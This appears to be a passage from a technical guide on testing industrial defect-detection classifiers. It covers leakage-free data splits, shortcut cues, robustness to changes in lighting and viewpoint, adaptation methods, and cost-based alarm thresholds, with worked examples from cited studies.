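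When there are few bearings, a strict split leaves few for training or testing. Plants can reduce this problem with grouped cross-validation, which keeps all the data from each bearing in the same part. Every bearing is then used for both training and testing, but never in the same round. Repeating the split also shows how much the result depends on which bearings are in the test. Vieira and colleagues used 100 different splits of the 17 Paderborn bearings they selected. Their best network had an average AUROC of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between splits, so a single split could easily have given 0.67 or 0.93.

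### What to keep together in photographs

The same rule applies to photographs. If two images share something that new images in use will not share with the training set, both belong in the training set or both belong in the test set.

In *Detection of Weld Surface Defects with Computer Vision Techniques*, Correia (2025) took three consecutive photographs of each weld position, so the 78 defect images show only 26 positions. All three images of porosity show the same weld and must stay together in either the training or the test set, so a model cannot be both trained and fairly tested on that class. The 12 defect images in the test set would show only four defective welds if each set of three stayed together.

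Images of different parts of one object raise the same problem. *A Comprehensive Case Study on the Performance of Machine Learning Methods* (2024) used 2,624 images of solar cells from 44 panels, or about 60 per panel, and put a random 80% in training. Almost every panel must therefore have cells in both the training and test sets. *PCBDet* (2023) avoided this by cutting images of 31 circuit boards into patches and keeping all the patches from seven boards for the test.

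Images from one batch, tool or camera session can be too alike to divide between training and test data. Parts from one batch may share a surface texture, and images from one session share the lighting and camera position. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical AI for Industrial Defect Classification in Welding Images* (2026) describes a public set of about 30,000 weld images, recorded at 55 frames per second. That is only about nine minutes of video, so a random split would put near-identical frames in both the training and test data. For cutting tools, it makes sense to keep all the data from one tool's life together. *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling, based on a process-integrated single-sensor approach* (2024) warns against random splits because each tool wears in its own way, and a model may learn that tool's pattern instead of wear in general.

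Rotated, cropped or brightened versions of an image belong in the same set as the original. *Multi-Scale PCB Defect Detection with YOLOv8 Network Improved via Pruning* (2025) describes expanding 693 circuit-board images to 10,668, about 15 versions of each, and then dividing them 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. If the researchers divided the versions at random, almost every test image had another version of itself in the training set. Splitting the originals first and altering only the training images prevents this overlap.

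### Measured leakage in factory images

There are few measurements of how much leakage inflates results on photographs of surface defects. The closest is in Ashraf's thesis, *Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line* (2026). Ashraf tested anomaly detection on polished steel sleeves, with 340 training images of sound sleeves and a test set of ten sound and 53 defective ones. In an early version, the test set included some training images by mistake, and the AUROC was substantially higher than on the clean split. Deliberately repeating the mistake had the same effect, but the thesis gives no figure for the increase.

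Arithmetic suggests the effect could be large. The first model had an AUROC of 0.53 on the clean test. Adding five memorized images of sound sleeves that all score lower than every image of a defective sleeve would raise this to (10 × 0.53 + 5 × 1)/15, or 0.69.

Other studies of factory images report large gaps between test accuracy and field accuracy, caused partly by leakage and partly by real differences between the images. In *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start* (2026), a classifier of milling tools was about 97% accurate on catalogue photographs but only about 51% accurate on photographs taken in the field. The catalogue showed the same tool with several surface finishes, and a random split had put these near-copies in both the training and test sets. But field photographs also look different from catalogue ones, so leakage explains only part of the 46-point gap.

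*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) classified the wear of three cutting tools from vibration signals. When the researchers held out each tool in turn for testing, the average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier, fell to 55.9%. Differences between the tools probably explain part of this fall. One tool took 69 passes to reach 0.08 mm of wear, while the others took 16 and 18. When the researchers defined the wear stages by the number of passes and added force and high-frequency sound signals, the score on held-out tools was 92.0%. A good score on unseen tools can therefore depend on a convenient definition of wear as well as on a correct split of the data.

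Stronger measurements come from outside manufacturing. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) compared random splits of eye scans with splits that kept each person's scans, or each scanned volume, together. The random splits raised the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, by between 0.07 and 0.43. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) added leaked frames to a clean split of road-camera images in steps of 10%. The first two steps each raised the detection scores by more than 12%, and no later step raised them by more than 5%, so a small leak can cause much of the inflation.

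Given these results, random splits very likely inflate scores on photographs of defects too. The size of the effect must vary a lot with how alike the images in each family are and whether they share a label, but researchers rarely report enough to estimate it. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies that classified photographs of waste. Twenty split the data by image, nine did not describe the split, and none split by physical object.

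Carvalho and colleagues point out that a popular collection of steel-defect images from Northeastern University in China has no separate test set. Each team therefore makes its own. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), for example, randomly split its images into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

### A procedure for splitting the data

**1. Name what will be new in use.** This determines which images belong together:

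| What the classifier will meet for the first time | What to keep on one side of the split |
|---|---|
| New parts from the same line | All images of each part, and preferably each batch |
| New cutting tools | All images from each tool's life |
| New bearings in familiar machines | All recordings of each bearing |
| New machines | Everything from each machine |

Many plants store vibration data by sensor and do not record when someone replaced a bearing. Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting the data by sensor in that case. Since a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, it is safer to keep all data from a group of nearby sensors in the same set, or all data from a machine if there are enough machines.

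**2. The groups are best recorded when the images are taken.** A serial number, batch number, tool number and time stamp are easy to record at the camera and hard to reconstruct later. If they are missing, software can search for near-identical images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) recommends removing leaked images from the training set or, if that is impossible, from the test set.

In inspection, a search for duplicate images can produce misleading matches, because two sound parts in the same holder look almost identical and a small defect barely changes the picture. *VISION Datasets* (2023) therefore compared only the defective regions. It linked images whose defects looked alike and kept each linked group on one side of the split between training and test data. It also kept the images of sound parts, because they are needed to measure false alarms.

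Engineers should split the data into training and test sets before doing anything else. If they scale the brightness of all images using an average that includes the test images, a little information about the test set enters the training. The same happens if they use the test images to choose features. They should work out such settings from the training images alone and then apply them unchanged to the test images.

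**4. Holding out later dates.** A plant with images from January to September could train on those up to June, use July for choosing models and thresholds, and test on August and September. This is closer to real use, in which the classifier always works on images taken after its training. Splitting the days at random would let the classifier learn from September's lighting and materials before being tested on August's. Images from the same tool or batch should still be kept together, so if a tool or batch was in use on both sides of a cut-off date, the plant should put all its images on one side or leave them out.

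Even a correct split by group and date does not remove cues that correlate with the label in every group, such as electrical interference in all the recordings of faulty machines.

**5. The final test set should be used only once.** Baitieva and colleagues found that papers on anomaly detection often use the test set to decide when to stop training, or report only the best of many training rounds. This leaks information even if no part appears in both the training and test data. Suppose a team tests 20 models on the same 50 faulty parts, and each model's true miss rate is 10%. If the models' errors are independent, there is about a 91% chance that the best one will miss no more than two parts, giving it a measured miss rate of 4% or less.

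The team should make all its choices using the validation images or grouped cross-validation, and write down the chosen model and threshold before running the final test. If the team changes the model after a disappointing result, the old test set becomes validation data, and the next final test requires images of new parts.

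## Testing for irrelevant image cues and changed conditions

A clean split between training and test data shows how well a classifier works on new parts under familiar conditions. However, a classifier can score well on this test while relying on something other than the fault. Suppose a plant photographs faulty parts at a repair bench and sound parts on the line, and the bench has a darker background. A classifier can get nearly every label right from the background alone. Splitting the images by part doesn't reveal this, because every faulty part in the test set has the dark background too.

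The background in this example is a shortcut, an image feature that is correlated with the label in the collected data but is not the fault itself. When the plant installs the classifier on the line, faulty parts have the same light background as sound ones, so the classifier passes them. The move from bench to line causes a distribution shift, a difference between the images used to build the model and those it classifies in use.

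Researchers also call reliance on the wrong cue the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small changes in his handler's posture and expression.

Even a classifier that relies on the right cue can make errors when conditions change. If a lamp dims, for example, a fine crack may no longer show in the image. A plant therefore needs to test both what its classifier relies on and how far conditions can change before the errors become unacceptable.

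### The resizing experiment

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* how a harmless-looking software change can make an inspection system miss defects. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

They built a simple anomaly detector called D2Neighbors, which stores whole images of sound items and compares each new image with them pixel by pixel. The distance between a new image x and a stored image u is

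‖x − u‖² = Σ (xᵢ − uᵢ)², summed over all pixels i.

The score is roughly the distance to the most similar stored images. The researchers used the five MVTec AD products on which this method worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The detector had an average F1 score of 0.92 (1 is perfect) and missed 4% of defective items.

Then they changed how the software shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method keeps one pixel for each pixel of the small image and discards the rest, which preserves grain and jagged edges. The new method uses antialiasing, which smooths the picture by blending neighbouring pixels. An engineer could easily make this change by updating an image library. With the smoother images, the miss rate rose to 26% and the F1 score fell to 0.80.

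The picture quality had improved, but part of every score had come from fine noise. As a made-up example, suppose a part's score is the sum of squared pixel differences between its new image and a stored image of a sound part. Each greyscale image has 50,176 pixels, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. A sound part then scores about 50,176 × 2 × 0.05², or 251. A defect that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 adds 100, so a defective part scores 351, and a threshold of 300 separates the two. If better resizing removes the noise from new images but not from the stored ones, the scores fall to 125 and 225, and the defective part passes too.

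PatchCore, which compares features from a pre-trained network instead of raw pixels, was less affected but not immune. The researchers also tried a repair, which was to blur every image slightly before the detector processes it:

| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, smoother resizing | F1 with blur, original resizing | F1 with blur, smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
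| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The paper doesn't give miss rates for PatchCore. PatchCore's F1 scores are averages over the same five products, so they don't show how well it would perform on the other ten.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem more to the design of the detectors than to the data. Supervised training tends to teach a network to ignore fine noise because noise doesn't help it predict the label, but a detector that only measures distance doesn't learn to do this. In support of this explanation, they found that the F1 score fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74, when they added up absolute differences instead of squared ones, which gives many small differences more weight.

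### What heat maps can miss

One common way to check for irrelevant cues is a heat map, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the score. Kauffmann and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the model, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. For D2Neighbors, the method assigns most of the score to the closest stored images, then divides each stored image's share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences from that image, (xᵢ − uᵢ)².

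If the map for a scratched part highlights a label in the corner, the engineer has found a likely shortcut. But the maps for D2Neighbors mostly highlighted the real defects, with some weaker colour in the background, so someone checking them might well have approved the detector.

In the made-up example, noise accounts for more than 70% of the defective part's score (251 of 351 points), but it is spread over the whole image at 0.005 per pixel. Each defective pixel contributes about 0.255, so the defect is about 50 times brighter on the map.

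The researchers found the noise by measuring how much each level of detail contributed to the score, as well as each pixel. They rewrote the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and then converted it back. This leaves the score unchanged and let them divide it among the patterns. The unexplained background contributions came mostly from the finest ripples.

A pixel map also can't show which property of a highlighted area affected the classification. A bright patch over a weld may mean that the classifier is responding to a crack or to the shine of one supplier's steel. *RobustDefect-LLM* shows operators maps made by Grad-CAM, another common method, but warns that these are not causal explanations. A suspicious map is a good reason to investigate, but a sensible-looking one is only weak evidence that the classifier relies on the fault.

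### Changing the suspected cue

A more direct test is to change the suspected cue and see whether the score changes. Masking covers the fault with a piece of sound surface from a similar image. If the classifier relies on the fault, its fault score should fall to the level of a sound part. If the score stays high, something else in the image is driving it. The edit itself may affect the score, especially with an anomaly detector, so the engineer should make the same edit on sound parts as a control. The reverse test is to paste the fault into an image of a sound part and see whether the score rises.

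It is easier to change the background by moving the part than by editing the image. An engineer can photograph the same 20 sound and 20 faulty parts at the repair bench and on the line, and compare the classifier's scores. The engineer can also remove the part from all the images and train a small classifier on what remains. If the small classifier predicts the label on held-out parts clearly better than chance, the background contains a shortcut that the main classifier could use, though it may not.

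Adding a suspected cue to every image also helps, because the cue then no longer predicts the label. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with CLIP, the image-matching model described earlier, after finding that it matched photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to every image reduced the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal features that responded most to text restored accuracy to 85.0%. In a factory, the cue could be an inspector's pen mark or a coloured tray.

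Comparing results by camera, work shift, supplier and machine requires only records of where each existing image came from. Kauffmann and colleagues give a medical example. They trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 on two merged collections of chest X-rays, only one of which included COVID-19 cases. On the 70 test X-rays without COVID-19, the false-alarm rate was 14%. All the false alarms were in the collection that included COVID-19 cases, where the classifier wrongly flagged about ten of the 25 X-rays without the disease, or 40%. The overall rate looked acceptable only because the other 45 X-rays came from the second collection, where the classifier flagged none.

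If one camera takes most of a plant's pictures of faulty parts, the classifier may learn to recognize the camera instead of the faults. The plant should first count the faulty and sound images from each camera to see whether the proportions differ a lot. An AUROC of 0.95 for all images together, but only 0.60 within each camera, would strongly suggest that the classifier has learned to recognize the camera. The remedy is to photograph both sound and faulty parts with every camera, on every background and in every work shift.

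### How AU-PRO measures marked defects

Much of the research on changed conditions measures how well a system locates defects. Many anomaly detectors score every pixel, and marking all the pixels above a threshold outlines the suspected defects. The per-region overlap (PRO) is the average share of each true defect region that the marked area covers. If M is the marked area and D₁ to D_K are the K true regions,

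PRO = (1/K) Σ |M ∩ Dₖ| / |Dₖ|, summed over k from 1 to K.

Suppose the true defects are a 1,000-pixel stain and a 10-pixel pit. If the detector marks the whole stain but misses the pit, it finds 99% of the defective pixels, but its PRO is 0.5 because each defect counts equally.

Lowering the threshold raises PRO but also marks more sound pixels as defective. AU-PRO, the area under the PRO curve, is the average PRO as the share of sound pixels wrongly marked rises from zero to a set limit, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The traditional limit is 0.30, which would allow 300,000 wrongly marked pixels in a defect-free image of a million. Some researchers now use 0.05, which gives much lower scores, so AU-PRO values with different limits are not comparable.

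AU-PRO is useful for improving a detector, but it doesn't show how many parts the system would wrongly pass or reject.

### Harder images and different light

In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) introduced the harder successor to MVTec AD mentioned earlier. It has more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Many of the items are shiny, transparent or piled up, and some defects are tiny. Every method they tested at release had an average AU-PRO below 0.60.

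The training images show only defect-free items, and the test images include lighting conditions that may not appear in the training images. MVTec, the company that publishes the dataset, keeps the correct answers for part of the test set secret and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a method on the test images.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026), an entry to a 2026 challenge, achieved an average F1 score for marking defective pixels of 0.574 under familiar lighting and 0.544 under mixed lighting. The previous year's best entry scored 0.538 and 0.514. Like PatchCore, SuperADD stores features of defect-free image patches, but it uses a newer pre-trained network and randomly varies the brightness of its training images by up to 20% either way.

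The averages combine very different scores for individual products. Under familiar lighting, the score was 0.885 for fabric but only 0.116 for cans, and mixed lighting reduced the score for cans to 0.004. Many of the defects on the cans are barely visible even to people. Wall plugs scored 0.792 on the public test images but only 0.264 on the secret ones under familiar lighting, which Roming and colleagues attribute mainly to subtler defects. A plant could similarly overestimate how well its system detects defects if its test set contains mostly obvious faults.

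The performance of some older methods drops much more when the lighting changes. *SuperAD* (2025), which describes the method that SuperADD builds on, reports that mixed lighting reduced the AU-PRO of the detector MSFlow by 51.1%.

Liang and Osorio Rivera measured how each lighting condition affected INP-Former, which scored 0.997 on MVTec AD and 0.634 on MVTec AD 2. The table shows their results with the default settings. Each row compares the same products under regular and changed light, and AU-PRO uses the stricter limit of 0.05.

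| Lighting | Products | AUROC, regular → changed | AU-PRO, regular → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | 8 | 0.682 → 0.693 | 0.328 → 0.333 |
| Underexposed | 8 | 0.682 → 0.642 | 0.328 → 0.281 |
| Other change 1 | 8 | 0.682 → 0.665 | 0.328 → 0.235 |
| Other change 2 | 7 | 0.662 → 0.660 | 0.323 → 0.289 |
| Other change 3 | 7 | 0.662 → 0.636 | 0.323 → 0.264 |

Underexposure did more harm than overexposure, but the differences are uncertain because each product has only 15 images of defective items and 4 to 12 of sound ones per condition. The "other" changes also differ from product to product.

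Even under regular lighting, the AUROC was only 0.682, so changed lighting does not explain most of the drop from 0.997 on the older benchmark. The products, defects and image sizes are different, and the new images are harder. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also warns about comparing results across benchmarks. To measure the effect of a change in conditions, researchers have to compare results within one benchmark, preferably on the same items.

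AUROC can also stay the same when changed conditions make the original threshold unreliable. In the table, it compares sound and defective items under the same light, so it doesn't fall if the new light lowers all their scores equally. In the resizing example above, the defective part still scored higher than the sound one after the change, but the system passed both at the original threshold. In an experiment in *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026), the system instead wrongly flagged sound items. A threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images of sound bottles flagged 100% when random noise was added.

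### Turbine blades from a new angle

When an inspector checks aircraft engine blades with a borescope, the viewpoint depends on the position of the port in the casing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, imitated this in the AeBAD dataset. The blades come from real engines or are full-size replicas. The main part of the dataset has 521 training images of sound blades and four test sets. One test set has the same conditions as training, and the other three have new backgrounds, new lighting and new viewpoints respectively. The new viewpoints mirror those used in training.

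The table shows the AUROC for several methods. NSA and DRAEM train on synthetic defects, and the others use features from pre-trained networks. MMR is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.601 |
| RD4AD | 0.824 | 0.843 | 0.855 | 0.719 |
| NSA | 0.665 | 0.488 | 0.555 | 0.559 |
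| DRAEM | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.616 | 0.623 |
| MMR | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.799 |

For the methods with pre-trained features, new backgrounds and lighting made little difference, but a new viewpoint hurt performance substantially. PatchCore's score fell mainly because defect-free areas looked abnormal from an unfamiliar angle, which raises false alarms. It still marked the true defects fairly well. Its PRO-based score fell only from 0.895 to 0.840, so a plant that looked only at that score would have underestimated the problem.

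MMR performs better on images from new viewpoints. During training, it hides 40% of each image and learns to predict the features of the hidden parts from the visible ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the way parts of a blade fit together changes less between conditions than the blade's appearance does. Even so, an AUROC of 0.799 is too low for a system to be used alone to determine whether a blade is safe.

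AeBAD also shows that comparisons across benchmarks can be misleading. PatchCore scored 0.991 on MVTec AD and 0.601 on AeBAD's new viewpoints, a gap of 0.39. But 0.24 of that gap was already present on AeBAD images taken under the training conditions, partly because the blades appear at different sizes and positions. Even comparisons between AeBAD's own test sets are imperfect, since the sets contain different images.

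There is less evidence on changes of camera and product variant. The resizing experiment resembles a camera replacement, because a new camera or its software may sharpen or smooth the picture differently. Liang and Osorio Rivera tested the extreme case of entirely new products. An INP-Former model trained on one large collection of products scored 0.692 on MVTec AD and 0.515 on VisA, two datasets of products it had not been trained on. After they retrained about 5% of its weights on the new products, it scored 0.982 and 0.944 respectively. A variant with a different colour or surface finish should cause less trouble than an entirely new product, but it could still cause some.

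### Planning a robustness test

The first step is to list the changes expected in the plant. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used a checklist of computer vision hazards organized by whether the change occurs in the light source, the space between object and camera, the object, or the camera. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries as relevant to changes in single images. A factory needs a much shorter list, but going through the same four places makes it harder to overlook a change.

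Next, the plant sets a range for each change from its own measurements:

| Expected change | How to find its range | How to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight or an ageing lamp | Log the light level at the part for several weeks | Dim the lamp or open the blinds |
| Position and angle of the part | Measure them in a few hundred stored images | Move and turn parts in the holder |
| Dirt or poor focus | Compare images from before and after cleaning | Use a dirty cover glass or move the lens |
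| New camera or software | Photograph the same parts with both set-ups | Run both versions on the same parts |
| New supplier or product variant | Collect sound parts from each | Include all of them in the test |
| Machine speed, load or sensor mounting, for signal images | Check the operating records | Record at several speeds and refit the sensor |

Hu and colleagues instead based their ranges on human performance. They asked about 2,000 people to recognize cars in pictures with changes such as blur, frost or low contrast, and required a classifier to tolerate as much change as people did. This is a useful minimum in a factory too, but the range of conditions in the plant should come first. If light on the line sometimes drops so low that an inspector can't see a crack, the plant still has to deal with those images, probably by improving the lighting.

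The test should use the same sound and faulty parts under every condition, and some of the faults should be only just unacceptable. Obvious faults can score so far above the threshold that they stay above it when conditions change, while small ones may already be close to it. INP-Former's AUROC on MVTec AD is almost perfect, but Liang and Osorio Rivera looked at the 250 images with the smallest defects and found that the model missed 36% of them when the threshold was two standard deviations above the average score of sound images.

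Engineers usually start by changing one thing at a time to find what causes each problem, but some changes do more harm together. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, tested a classifier that BMW uses to check brand emblems on cars. They photographed an emblem at 100 combinations of brightness and rotation, then calculated how much of the variation in the classifier's output came from each. Brightness alone explained 23%, rotation alone explained 37%, and the remaining 40% came from their interaction, which testing each factor separately would have missed.

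These shares are rough because the fitted model they come from had a relative error of 0.23. They also depend on the ranges tested. The researchers rotated the emblem by up to 180 degrees in either direction, which would be far too much for a plant where emblems are rarely more than a few degrees off.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Four factors at three levels each give 81 combinations, and each combination requires new photographs of all the parts. Bahr and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling instead. For 20 tests, this method divides each factor's range into 20 slices and uses each slice once, so even a few tests cover the whole range of every factor. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) reports a more thorough test, with objects photographed from several viewpoints under ten kinds of lighting.

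Engineers can simulate many changes in software with little effort, which helps them decide what to test on real parts. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, a steel-defect classifier's accuracy fell from 99.3% on ordinary images to 87.8% with a mild mixture of simulated changes, and below 40% with stronger ones. But darkening a picture in software doesn't move its shadows or reflections, so engineers need real photographs to test the most important changes.

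The threshold must stay fixed throughout, because choosing a new one for each condition would hide the errors the plant would actually see. The results might look like this hypothetical example:

| Condition | Missed, of 50 faulty parts | Flagged, of 200 sound parts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 4 |
| Light 20% lower | 6 | 1 |
| Part turned by 5 degrees | 2 | 31 |
| Both changes | 9 | 38 |

In dimmer light, misses increase and false alarms decrease, which suggests that the fault scores have fallen for all parts. Steadier lighting or a different threshold may solve this. When both changes occur together, misses and false alarms both increase. Moving the threshold would then reduce one only by increasing the other, so the plant needs a better holder or training images that include these conditions.

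Using the same parts each time also makes small differences easier to interpret. Suppose the classifier makes five new misses under the dimmer light and corrects none. If the lighting had no effect and each changed verdict was equally likely to be a new miss or a correction, the chance that all five would be new misses is 1 in 32.

### Adapting to new conditions without hiding defects

If conditions have already changed, the simplest fix is often to change them back, for example by replacing the lamp. When that isn't possible, engineers can retrain the classifier or adjust its features. Han and colleagues' method, SPARC, needs only two to eight images of sound parts taken under the new conditions, which someone has to check first. At each position in the image, it finds the ways in which these parts differ from one another and treats those differences as harmless. If f is a patch's list of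 features, μ is the average for the sound parts at that position, and the columns of V are the directions in which those parts differ, the corrected features are

f − VVᵀ(f − μ).

Suppose a patch has two features, and two sound parts measure (2, 1) and (4, 1) at the same position. Their average is (3, 1), and they differ only in the first feature. SPARC therefore corrects a new patch at (7, 1) to (3, 1), which removes a harmless difference in brightness. It leaves a scratch at (3, 5) unchanged. But it also corrects a stain at (8, 1) to (3, 1), the same value as the average sound part. The correction can't distinguish a defect from a harmless difference if both change the same features.

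With eight defect-free images per product, PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD 2 rose from 0.687 to 0.836. On AeBAD it rose only from 0.641 to 0.663, and on VisA, which has no deliberate change of conditions, it fell slightly from 0.943 to 0.939. Han and colleagues gave the same eight images to other correction methods, which improved detection much less, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain.

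Some of the improvement on MVTec AD 2 probably comes from leakage, though. The dataset shows the same scenes under several kinds of light, so one of the eight images could show the same items as a test image. When the researchers removed every test image that shared a scene with one of the eight, the detection gains shrank but remained positive for most methods. The results for locating defects were mixed. A plant should expect the smaller gains, since it will always be inspecting new parts.

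Muhamath's method, ShiftSplit-AD, needs no images from the new conditions. It compares each image patch with the nearest stored defect-free patch, then separates the pattern of differences that many patches share from the differences that stand out in a few. A change in lighting should affect most of the image, while a defect should affect only a small area. Scoring only the local differences raised the AUROC on AeBAD from 0.678 to 0.729.

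However, defects also have patterns that several patches share. For damage from foreign objects such as stones or birds, the AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.780, but it rose for the other three kinds of blade defect. On four MVTec AD products without changed conditions, the average fell from 0.989 to 0.913, so a plant that switched on this correction as a precaution would probably make its system worse.

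The blur that improved PatchCore's average score on five products in the resizing experiment carries a similar risk. Too much blur would remove a hairline crack along with the noise, because both are fine detail.

Every adaptation therefore needs a test on real faults photographed under the new conditions. Fewer false alarms are not enough evidence that it works, because a correction that erased every defect from the images would also reduce false alarms. The engineer should test the system on the same faulty parts before and after the adaptation and examine each part that it used to catch and now misses.

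The images used for adaptation need checking just as carefully. When Han and colleagues replaced some of the eight images of defect-free parts with defective ones, adaptation still improved AUROC on average with up to three defective images, but defect localization declined sooner. If a worn tool has left the same mark on all eight parts, comparing them with one another won't reveal it, and an inspector who sees only those parts may think the mark is normal. Comparing them with a part made before the change is a simple safeguard.

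## Setting the alarm threshold and handling uncertain cases

A plant has to choose the score at which it stops a part or sends a technician to a machine. The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. For some images, asking a person or taking another picture is cheaper than either passing or rejecting the part.

### The cost rule

Suppose a part with a certain image is faulty with probability p. Passing it costs, on average, p times the cost of a miss. Rejecting it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

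p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

which is the same as

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a missed defect costs 500 euros and a false alarm costs 2 euros for a second inspection, the alarm threshold is a defect probability of 2/502, or about 0.4%. The plant should therefore reinspect a part even if it is 99.5% likely to be sound. Out of 200 such parts, reinspecting the 199 sound ones costs 398 euros, while passing the one faulty part costs 500 euros.

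The table applies these costs to the earlier batch of 10,000 parts, 50 of them defective:

| Setting | Missed defects | False alarms | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% miss rate, 2% false-alarm rate | 1 | 199 | 500 + 398 = 898 |
| 10% miss rate, 0.2% false-alarm rate | 5 | about 20 | 2,500 + 40 = 2,540 |
| Reject every part | 0 | 9,950 | 19,900 |
| Pass every part | 50 | 0 | 25,000 |

The second setting produces 25 errors, compared with 200 for the first, but costs nearly three times as much. The first is cheaper whenever a miss costs more than about 45 times as much as a false alarm, so the plant can choose it without knowing whether a miss costs 300 euros or 1,000.

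The rule requires a true probability, which many scores are not. For the earlier example of a network trained with a weight of 199 on faulty images, the 0.4% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.44. PatchCore's distances aren't probabilities at all. In such cases engineers can calculate the average cost per part at each possible threshold t:

π × m(t) × C(miss) + (1 − π) × f(t) × C(false alarm).

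Here m(t) and f(t) are the miss rate and false-alarm rate on validation images, and π is the prevalence of faults on the production line. Using the validation set's prevalence instead would usually make the threshold too strict, because faults tend to be far more common in these sets than on the line.

The alarm threshold, like other choices, should not be set using the test images. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) acknowledges choosing its first-stage threshold this way, to catch all 20 defective images in a test set of 249. At that threshold, the first stage also flagged 49.3% of the 229 sound images. A threshold based on separate sound images would have flagged only about two of those 229, and the paper suggests looking for a better setting between the two thresholds.

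### When cost is the wrong measure

A plant that makes brake parts should first set the highest miss rate it will accept, then find the threshold that achieves it, because it cannot sensibly put a price on an injury and weigh that against the cost of false alarms. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* describes a simple way to do this. Engineers set the threshold so that only the permitted share of known faulty items scores below it, then count how many sound items score above it. In the paper's example, allowing 5% misses led to 1.42% false alarms.

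If the resulting false alarms cost too much, the plant needs better images, a better classifier or a second kind of test, because loosening the threshold would break the miss-rate limit. Verifying a very low limit also requires many faulty examples, since 50 faulty parts are too few to measure a 0.1% miss rate.

Setting the threshold by cost can also mislead when staff time is limited. The rule assigns the same cost to the thousandth false alarm of the day as to the first, but if inspectors can recheck only 100 parts per shift, more alarms than that will hold up production or lead them to rush their checks.

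### Weekly checks on 200 machines

Suppose a plant takes images of 200 machines every week, which makes 10,400 checks a year. In one check out of 500, the machine will soon fail and the fault is already visible. The classifier misses 10% of these faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks.

| | Checks per year | Alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| Failure coming | about 21 | about 19 |
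| No failure coming | about 10,379 | about 104 |

About 15% of the alarms are correct, so the crew finds nothing on most visits. The visits may still be worthwhile. If a visit costs 150 euros and a breakdown costs 10,000, then under the cost rule the crew should visit whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1.5%.

### Two alarms in a row

A plant might try to reduce false alarms by acting only when a machine raises an alarm two weeks in a row. If the checks were independent, the chance of this happening with a sound machine would be 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, and the plant would get about one false alarm a year instead of 104.

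But the cause of the first false alarm is often still there a week later. Suppose two of the 200 machines have badly mounted sensors and raise a false alarm every week, while the other 198 never do. They also produce 104 false alarms a year, or 1% of all checks. Requiring two alarms in a row removes only the first alarm on each machine and leaves 102.

Errors are likely to repeat because the peculiarities of individual bearings that networks learned in the tests by Vieira and colleagues don't change from week to week. Errors depend on each other even more when images are taken frequently. Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants*, use heat images taken one to five minutes apart and note that successive images depend on each other and follow a daily pattern. A second alarm two minutes after the first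 therefore adds very little evidence.

A plant can estimate the rule's benefit from its own records by counting how often a false alarm is followed by another at the next check. If this happens half the time, the rule reduces 104 false alarms to about 52.

The rule also increases misses. If a fault is visible at two checks before the failure, and the misses are independent, the classifier has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of detecting it both times, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 19%. If the fault is visible at only one check, as in the example above, the rule never catches it. Even when the rule works, the alarm comes a week later. In the earlier example of a fault that takes 20 days to cause failure, waiting for the second weekly image could leave the plant one day to spare.

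It is usually better to repeat the check within hours and in a different way, for example by refitting the sensor or photographing the part from another angle. This takes less time, and the second result is less likely to repeat the first one's error.

### Score calibration

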